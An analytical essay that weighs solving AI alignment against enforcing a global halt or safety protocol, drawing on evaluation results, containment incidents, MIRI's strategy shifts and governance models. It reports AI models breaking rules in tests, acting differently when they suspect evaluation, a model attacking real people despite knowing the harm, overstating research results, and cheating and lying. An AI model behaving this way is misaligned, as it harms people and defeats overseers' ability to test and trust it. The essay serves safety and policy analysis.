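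The drop from 39% to 3.1% suggests that developers can greatly reduce a problem once they know about it, but the remaining failures may still be too common to ignore. Suppose a model does a million tasks a day, and one in every 10,000 involves a situation like those in the test. The model would meet 100 such situations a day and break the rules in about three. That is one violation in about 320,000 tasks, or 50 times the rate of fatal accidents in aviation, although most violations would do little or no harm.

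The sandbox result also predicts real use only if the model behaves the same way outside tests. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the British institute's December findings, says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It could have considered the possibility without believing it, and people in an odd situation might well wonder the same thing.

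Anthropic used a narrower measure. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each record from an automated audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped what the model did. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that this awareness had influenced a concrete choice (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of records, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made that behaviour better or worse.

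If that effect is large, tests can greatly understate how often a model breaks the rules. Suppose a model breaks the rules 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspected a test in 96% of test runs but only 10% of real tasks, testers would measure a failure rate of about 1.8%, while the rate in real use would be about 18%.

Suspecting that a situation isn't real can also make a model behave worse, as seems to have happened when Mythos 5 concluded that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model thought the situation wasn't real.

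Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the British institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that "Alignment is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. They found that many of the features of AI models that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. Drawing on 25 interviews with experts, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues had warned in *Loss of Oversight* in May that such weakening was likely without effective intervention.

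Outside reviewers have had limited means to check Anthropic's ratings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is, by its own description, "relatively lightweight" and relies only on the company's own August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low, but thinks Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". The rating is probably a reasonable judgement about one model in late 2026, but it gives little idea of how the same methods would work on superintelligence.

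OpenAI had a containment problem in the same period. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

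These measures limit what a misaligned model can reach, but don't change what it would try to do. They would matter most at level 7 of the difficulty scale, where researchers have to learn from experiments on dangerous systems. If developers can't contain those systems, level 7 is no easier than level 8. OpenAI has also begun to require safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. A safety case is more like a proof than a list of test scores is, because others can look for weak steps in it, but much of its evidence still comes from tests.

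### Whether AI can do the research

If AI could do alignment research, people might only have to align a system good enough to take over the work. Leike's hope depends on this possibility. Automating the research would also change the comparison with enforcement, because a problem that would take human researchers 30 years might take AI two.

AI is not yet a very good researcher. METR (2026) considers Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thinks the model probably cannot fully automate AI research and development. Alignment may be harder to automate than other AI research, because nobody can simply check whether a method will work on a superintelligence.

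Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test of whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Such overstatement is a nuisance when someone can run the method and see that it falls short, but it could be disastrous in alignment research, where a faulty method might look successful until people relied on it.

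Anthropic found a similar mix of strengths and weaknesses in a biology exercise, parts of which Mowshowitz quotes. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate the originality of small changes to existing work. AI can already save researchers a lot of time, but researchers still need to judge which of its ideas are good.

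Barak thinks AI should do more and more safety research, but he doesn't expect an "AI scientist" to solve alignment. He argues that by the time AI can do this research better than any person, companies will already be using powerful AI throughout the economy. He also thinks safety will need many layers of protection rather than one brilliant idea, and people take a long time to put them in place. For example, cryptographers knew in 1996 that MD5, a common method for checking whether someone has altered a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks followed in 2004, and many systems were still using it in 2020.

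AI also speeds up the development of more capable models. If it doubled the pace of both safety and capabilities research, researchers would complete the same amount of safety work before each new level of capability, but companies and governments would have half as long to adopt that work. Barak would therefore reserve a large, fixed share of computing power for safety at all times, instead of waiting for an AI scientist.

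### Whether one success is enough

The argument that enforcement is harder depends on researchers having to solve alignment only once. The online essay *alignment is infinite* disputes this. It compares alignment to mathematics and science, which no finite method could complete, and argues that thinking about alignment will have to keep developing for as long as minds do. This may be true of alignment in general, but a safety protocol doesn't require a complete solution. Engineers can build a safe bridge without completing physics, and an alignment method that worked up to some level of capability could be enough if the protocol banned more capable systems.

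Unless an alignment method carries over from one model to the next, developers have to align each new model separately. Anthropic released new versions of its top models on 1 September and 9 November 2026, ten weeks apart. Five developers working at that pace would release 26 models a year, or 520 over 20 years. If each release had a 99.9% chance of being properly aligned, the chance that all 520 were properly aligned would be about 59%.

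This is the actor-year calculation with releases instead of actor-years, and it has the same weaknesses. A general method could raise the 99.9%, but developers would still have to apply it correctly every time.

Stopping alignment training halfway can be worse than not starting it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible before training it to refuse harmful requests. In Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), *Safeguarding the safeguards*, a tester of the early version recalls pretending to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. A careless developer might have released that version, though nobody has suggested that OpenAI meant to.

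Guest and colleagues also describe a "dangerous valley", in which alignment work makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for everyone else. Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer $10 billion and bring society $50 billion in benefits, while a disaster would cost the developer $20 billion and society $2 trillion. The developer will release the system if the chance of disaster is below 50%, but society can expect to benefit only if it is below 2.5%. If alignment research cuts the chance from 60% to 10%, the developer will release the system, and society can expect to lose $150 billion. Partial success at alignment therefore leaves society worse off unless a regulator can block the release.

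Casper objects more broadly to treating alignment as the main task. In his essay, he argues that alignment is enough for safety only if the people who control AI are reliably responsible and benevolent, and if the combined effects of many people's choices don't cause a catastrophe. He compares AI with nuclear technology. Engineers have more or less solved the technical problem, since reactors reliably produce electricity and bombs reliably destroy cities, but nuclear war is still a danger. He therefore wants AI safety researchers to put much more effort into government capacity, transparency and preparing for disasters, and expects this work never to end.

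Judging by past wars and engineering disasters, he also thinks a future AI catastrophe is very unlikely to come from people who were following the best safety practices of their time. The incidents of 2026 partly support his view, because four of the five Claude cases began with a misconfiguration. But the British institute had set up its test in its usual way, and Mythos 5 still acted against real people. The nuclear comparison is also incomplete, because a bomb has no aims of its own, so its builders never had to worry that it would pass every test and then choose a different target. If nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, even developers who follow the best existing practices could cause a catastrophe.

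One commenter on Casper's essay similarly argues that, to avoid extinction, people must either never build superintelligence, or both work out adequate safety practices and make sure that everyone follows them. The commenter considers each task very hard. Some laboratories study dangerous viruses without strict enough precautions, but inventing better precautions was still worthwhile. Casper replies that he is glad alignment methods exist, but that leading companies give them more attention than their usefulness justifies. He adds that progress on alignment can also speed up AI development and make misuse more dangerous.

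Another commenter disagrees that the task is never-ending, and argues that systems much smarter than people, if people could control or align them, would solve most of today's coordination problems. The difficult period would then last a few decades at most and end when humanity handed control to a successor, such as aligned AI or people with enhanced intelligence. Casper doubts that ordinary institutions will lose control in this way, and worries that people could use the idea to justify harmful actions.

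In an earlier essay, *Avoiding perpetual risk from TAI*, Casper sets out what it would take to end the danger from transformative AI. Whoever controlled the technology would have to keep others from having it, be benevolent, stay in power and succeed at alignment. He thinks such a regime may be very hard to establish, and that most of the difficulty is in governance. If it were established, its builders might need to succeed at alignment only once. But they would be giving an AI lasting control, so a mistake that would be easy to correct in an ordinary product could be permanent.

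## Weighing the two difficulties

People's views on which task is harder don't determine what they recommend. Casper thinks most of the difficulty lies in governance, while Yudkowsky thinks researchers are nowhere near solving alignment, yet both want much more effort on governance. Yudkowsky (in 2008) and Dynomight both thought enforcement was harder but recommended different things.

### Who thinks what, and why

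Yudkowsky rated enforcement as the harder task in 2008, and Dynomight tentatively did too. Enforcement has to work on even the least careful group, while a technical problem can be solved by one careful group. Yudkowsky concluded that people should work on alignment, because halting a technology would require everyone to cooperate, which he considered impossible. Dynomight worries that technical alignment is "only the beginning of our problems".

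The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) now thinks alignment is the harder task and wants governments to halt AI development until researchers have solved it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence, because they still fail at much easier problems. For example, users can trick current models into breaking their developers' rules, and the models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie about it. The paper adds that even a 10% risk of extinction would justify a halt, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. An essayist in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) agrees that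 an international ban is the main action needed, because other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Others say both tasks are necessary, because a safe method does not protect anyone from a developer who ignores it and a halt without research only postpones the danger. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open how to divide money and attention between the two, and even MIRI's staff disagreed about that. When the institute made policy and public communication its priorities, its researcher Lisa Thiergart dissented in a note to the announcement. She thought MIRI was better at research and should aim more of it at helping regulators, for example by developing ways to measure whether a system meets a safety standard.

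A fourth view is that the comparison is a mistake, because AI is a fairly normal technology that governments can manage like other risky ones. Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI*, argues that AI is dangerous in the way physics and biology are, though perhaps more so. Ten years ago computers could not understand what people meant, and now they can, which Gyges takes as proof that alignment is solvable. Training a frontier model also takes too much electricity to do in a basement, so there are perhaps five companies to worry about instead of thousands of places. On this view, campaigning for a ban makes it harder to get support for more useful measures, such as safety tests and conditions for releasing a model.

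The point about electricity is good, but it applies to training a model, not to running a stolen or published copy. It also helps the case for a treaty, since five companies are much easier to inspect than thousands of basements. The claim about alignment is weaker, because understanding what people want is not enough. Mythos 5 could tell researchers that an attack would harm real people and still carry it out. Gyges also doubts that society can make good collective decisions about AI, which is close to saying that coordination is the harder part.

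Dynomight and MIRI disagree partly because they ask different questions. Dynomight supposes that researchers have already solved alignment and asks what is left to do. MIRI asks whether they can solve it before somebody builds superintelligence. Both could be right, since solving alignment in 50 years might be easier than enforcing a protocol forever, while solving it in five might be harder than arranging a temporary halt.

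### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He soon decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he says that civilisation isn't handling the problem and that he doesn't expect this to change, so MIRI's mission is to "just go do it". His 2008 chapter had the same local strategy.

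MIRI began a new programme of alignment research in 2017. In December 2020 Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and MIRI changed its priorities the same year.

According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the institute used to have "much more hope" of dealing with proliferation through aligned AI, because enforcing a treaty seemed so obviously difficult. It then became less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and more hopeful about policy because the public and politicians took the danger more seriously than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week, and the majority leader opened a forum in the US Senate by asking everyone present how likely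 they thought an AI doomsday was. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the institute as more hopeful about agreements between governments, but only "relatively speaking".

Yudkowsky's view that a treaty is very hard to achieve has not changed much. In 2008 he considered solving alignment extremely difficult and a worldwide halt impossible. By 2024 MIRI considered a halt very unlikely and a technical solution in time even less likely. It wrote that its policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed worse. The order changed mainly because the estimated chance of solving alignment fell so far, though the estimated chance of a halt also rose a little. Yudkowsky still expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless researchers solve alignment first. A reviewer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, noted in December 2025 that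 his pessimism had stayed the same since 2022 while AI had changed a great deal. The reviewer considers the central thesis of Yudkowsky's book with Soares unproven.

Yudkowsky's proposed halt is also a different kind of strategy from the one he rejected. By his 2008 reasoning, a halt that required every small group to agree would still be impossible, but MIRI's draft treaty doesn't require that. According to MIRI's *Summary*, members don't have to enforce the ban on countries outside the treaty, but they must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so. The drafters expect that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could bring in other developers or suppress their projects. This is closer to what Yudkowsky called a majoritarian strategy, backed by force against those who refuse. It depends on dangerous AI needing large numbers of chips, which a coalition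 can find and seize. If somebody learned to build superintelligence on a few ordinary computers, his old objection would apply again.

Yudkowsky has also reversed his position on human enhancement. In 2008 he compared making a human brain superintelligent to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747, and warned that waiting for enhanced researchers could be fatal if AI arrived first. He and Soares now want enhanced researchers to solve alignment, and they address his earlier warning by proposing a halt to AI development so that nobody builds superintelligence during the wait.

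The evidence for these changes is mixed. One commenter on MIRI's announcement estimates that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The commenter thinks alignment might look hopeless until someone finds the right concepts, perhaps within ten years, much as physicists spent decades looking for the ether, a substance supposed to carry light, until Einstein showed they didn't need it. MIRI's failed programme is good evidence against its own methods but weaker evidence against other approaches. Its reasons for political hope were also weak, since public attention does not commit governments to anything. Nearly three years after the announcement, the United States and China have a dialogue on AI but no limits on what either may build.

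Even if alignment was easy, there were reasons to give up the old plan of having a small team build friendly AI quickly and in secret. Dai (2025) argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that such a team could never have checked its solution well enough. In cryptography, published security proofs have been found years later to rely on a false assumption, even though the whole field could examine them. Dai's opponent in the comments replies that it might be right to use a solution that really had survived thorough checking, but Dai thinks a secret team could not do that checking.

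Yudkowsky now sees little value in anything except a treaty, which he argued for again in April 2026 in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He calls any result of his book short of a treaty "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death" in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. That follows if alignment is almost impossible in the time available. But if there is even a moderate chance that alignment is easier than he thinks, better safety research and testing would be worth much more than he suggests.

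### The alignment tax

How hard it is to make developers adopt a safe method depends largely on the alignment tax, which can be money, delay or lost capability. Dynomight explains lost capability by comparing the most capable of all possible AIs with the most capable safe one. Since safe AIs are a subset of all possible AIs, the best safe AI can at most equal the best AI overall. The tax is zero only if the two are equally capable.

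That limit is theoretical, because developers never find the best possible system in practice. A method that makes their model safer may therefore also make it more useful. Training on people's ratings did both for chatbots, and companies adopted it without a treaty. The alignment tax would probably be higher for methods such as slow human supervision or months of experiments in secure containment. Nobody can measure it for superintelligence, because nobody knows how to build a safe one.

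If making a model safe takes extra compute, it also causes a delay. Suppose a safe model takes twice as much compute to train. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer that couldn't afford the extra compute would have to wait ln 2 / ln 3 years, or about seven and a half months, for better algorithms to make up the difference. That is slightly more than the average American lead over China. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the wait is about three and a half months. Either delay would matter little to a developer with a three-year lead, but one in a close race might think that waiting would make it lose.

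Lowering the tax makes enforcement easier. Suppose an unsafe system would be worth $100 billion to its developer and the tax is 20%. The developer gains $20 billion by ignoring the safe method. If inspectors have a 40% chance of catching it, the fine must exceed $50 billion to make cheating unprofitable. With a 2% tax, a fine of a little over $5 billion would be enough. Governments could also pay part of the tax, as richer countries paid factories to stop using CFCs.

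Subsidies help less when making an AI safe also makes it less capable. A government that expects its safe military AI to lose to a rival's unsafe one would not accept a subsidy as compensation. It might accept the lost capability if its rival accepted the same loss, since neither would then gain on the other, but it would need a way to verify that the rival had done so.

### How progress on one task affects the other

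A halt gives alignment researchers more time, which Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, gives as one of the main reasons for a treaty. How much it helps depends on how fast the research goes and how long the halt lasts. Let *a* be the yearly chance that researchers solve alignment and *c* the yearly chance that the halt collapses. If both stay constant, the chance that the solution comes first is about

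*a* / (*a* + *c*)

The table compares this with having only three years before someone builds superintelligence. It assumes a 3% yearly chance that the halt collapses.

| Yearly chance of solving alignment | Solved within three years, without a halt | Solved before the halt collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 77% |
| 5% | 14% | 63% |
| 2% | 6% | 40% |

The halt makes success about three times as likely in the first row and nearly seven times as likely in the last. But it might slow the research, because alignment researchers would have no new frontier models to study and get less help from AI. If a halt cut their yearly chance of success from 10% to 5%, their chance of finishing in time would be 63% instead of 77%, which is still much better than the 27% without a halt.

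Technical work helps enforcement in turn. If engineers can build chips that reveal their activity and resist tampering, inspectors can allow more harmless uses and make fewer visits. Better tests of dangerous capabilities would help persuade governments to sign a treaty. The halt's drafters warn that delay could make verification harder, since chips may spread and AI may start to speed up its own development. The tools are therefore worth building before governments agree to use them.

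Progress on alignment can also make a race more likely. In the earlier game between two states, mutual restraint was worth 10 and building superintelligence alone was worth 12. Restraint became possible once both governments put the risk of catastrophe at one in three, which lowered the value of building alone to 8. Suppose alignment research convinces them that the risk has fallen to 10%. Building alone is then worth 10.8, more than restraint, so both states race. If they are right about the risk, successful research has replaced a stable halt with a 10% chance of catastrophe. Further progress would reduce that risk again, so the danger is greatest when AI seems safe enough for governments to race but is not safe.

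Support for a halt could weaken in the same way. In the comments on MIRI's announcement, one defender of its shift said they would be "much less gung-ho about government intervention" if they expected researchers to solve alignment in time. Another commenter worried about false progress that most people can't tell from real progress. If MIRI's whole message were that alignment is hard, such progress could destroy its credibility and make it difficult to warn people about anything else.

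### Two routes to safety

Some illustrative numbers show why ranking the two tasks doesn't settle what to do. One route is to solve alignment in time and then get every relevant actor to adopt the solution. If the first step has a 70% chance of success and the second then has a 30% chance, the route works 21% of the time. The other route is to achieve a halt that lasts long enough and then solve alignment. With chances of 30% and 90%, it works 27% of the time. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the order:

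| Assumptions | Solve alignment in time, then adoption | Halt, then solve alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 70% × 30% = 21% | 30% × 90% = 27% |
| Adoption is more likely | 70% × 50% = 35% | 30% × 90% = 27% |
| Alignment is much harder | 5% × 30% = 1.5% | 30% × 40% = 12% |
| A halt is nearly impossible | 70% × 30% = 21% | 5% × 90% = 4.5% |

Under the starting guesses, the two routes are equally good when the chance of adoption is about 39%. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to say which route is better.

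In the first row, the political step is the less likely one on both routes, so enforcement is harder than alignment, but the halt is still the better route. Someone can therefore believe that enforcement is harder and still sensibly campaign for a treaty. The third row is closer to MIRI's view. There, a solution in time is so unlikely that even a difficult halt looks much better.

The second route also has a third step, since every relevant actor still has to adopt the safe method after the halt. If the chance of that were 30%, the route's chance of success would fall from 27% to about 8%. But a world that had sustained a halt would already have inspectors, a register of chips and some practice at cooperating. If these raised the chance of adoption to 80%, the route's chance of success would be about 22%, close to the first route's 21%.

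Governments could try for a halt and, if that failed, still hope that researchers solved alignment in time. With the starting guesses, a halt would lead to success in 22% of cases. In the 70% of cases without a halt, the alignment route would still have a 21% chance of success. The combined chance of success is about 36%.

This assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, which some critics of a pause deny. Anton Leicht, whom Gyges recommends, thinks a campaign for a pause will probably fail and leave the politics of AI much worse. Suppose adoption has a 50% chance, so that the first route alone would work 35% of the time. Trying for a halt is then a mistake only if failure would nearly halve that 35%, to below about 19%. A bitter political fight might do that. A halt that restrained only the most careful developers might be worse, since it would help the careless ones catch up.

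MIRI suggests that governments that aren't ready for a halt could build an "off switch", the laws and technology they would need to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later. This would raise the chance of a halt after some alarming event without requiring anyone to stop now. It might also make a safe method easier to enforce, since inspectors would need many of the same tools.

### Three strategies compared

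Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024) examine more systematically how the best plan depends on the difficulty of alignment. They reviewed the literature on AI governance, talked to experts and identified three broad strategies in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, published on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

Under cooperative development, several developers keep working under regulation and use their best systems to strengthen the world's defences before dangerous AI spreads. Under strategic advantage, one country or a small alliance tries to build aligned AI first and keep its lead. A global moratorium halts development, which could resume later.

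They then judged which strategy looks best for different levels of alignment difficulty and different lengths of time until transformative AI. They used a ten-level scale of difficulty like the one described earlier. Their conclusions are roughly these:

| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough (levels 1–3) | Strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
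| Experimental methods are enough (levels 4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Nothing known is enough (levels 8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, at least if under 10 years | Cooperative development |

The harder alignment is, the more enforcement the world needs, at least if time is short. Martin and his colleagues call a race at difficulty levels 8 to 10 a "suicide race", because any powerful system would turn against people no matter who built it. With more than 20 years to go, they prefer cooperative development even if alignment is very hard, since researchers might find a safer kind of AI and governments might learn to cooperate better. Starting a moratorium too early could waste political support that governments would need later.

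The analysis compares the three strategies but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is to work. It assumes that all three are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them, which Martin and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They think cooperative development would be the easiest to get governments to adopt and a moratorium the hardest, but they argue that a moratorium may be more practical than it looks because it could build on existing controls on chips. The other strategies also have serious problems, since cooperative development requires maintaining safety standards among competitors, and strategic advantage requires avoiding both war and dictatorship while its developers hurry.

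The table assumes feasibility, which leaves out much of what people disagree about. Someone who thinks a moratorium has a 2% chance of happening won't be persuaded by a table that recommends one for hard alignment. The table's boundaries also reflect three people's judgement, without data or a model that others could test, so other experts could fill it in quite differently.

Nobody knows which row of the table describes the real world. Suppose officials are 80% sure that alignment is easy. If they are right, going ahead carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, and if they are wrong, an 80% risk. The overall risk is then about 18%, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the case they thought unlikely. Choosing the best strategy for the most likely row could therefore be a serious mistake.

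The entries for strategic advantage are especially open to dispute. Katzke later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues that such a race is dangerous even for the winner. A reader who accepts that argument would replace most of those entries with a moratorium, even where alignment is fairly easy.
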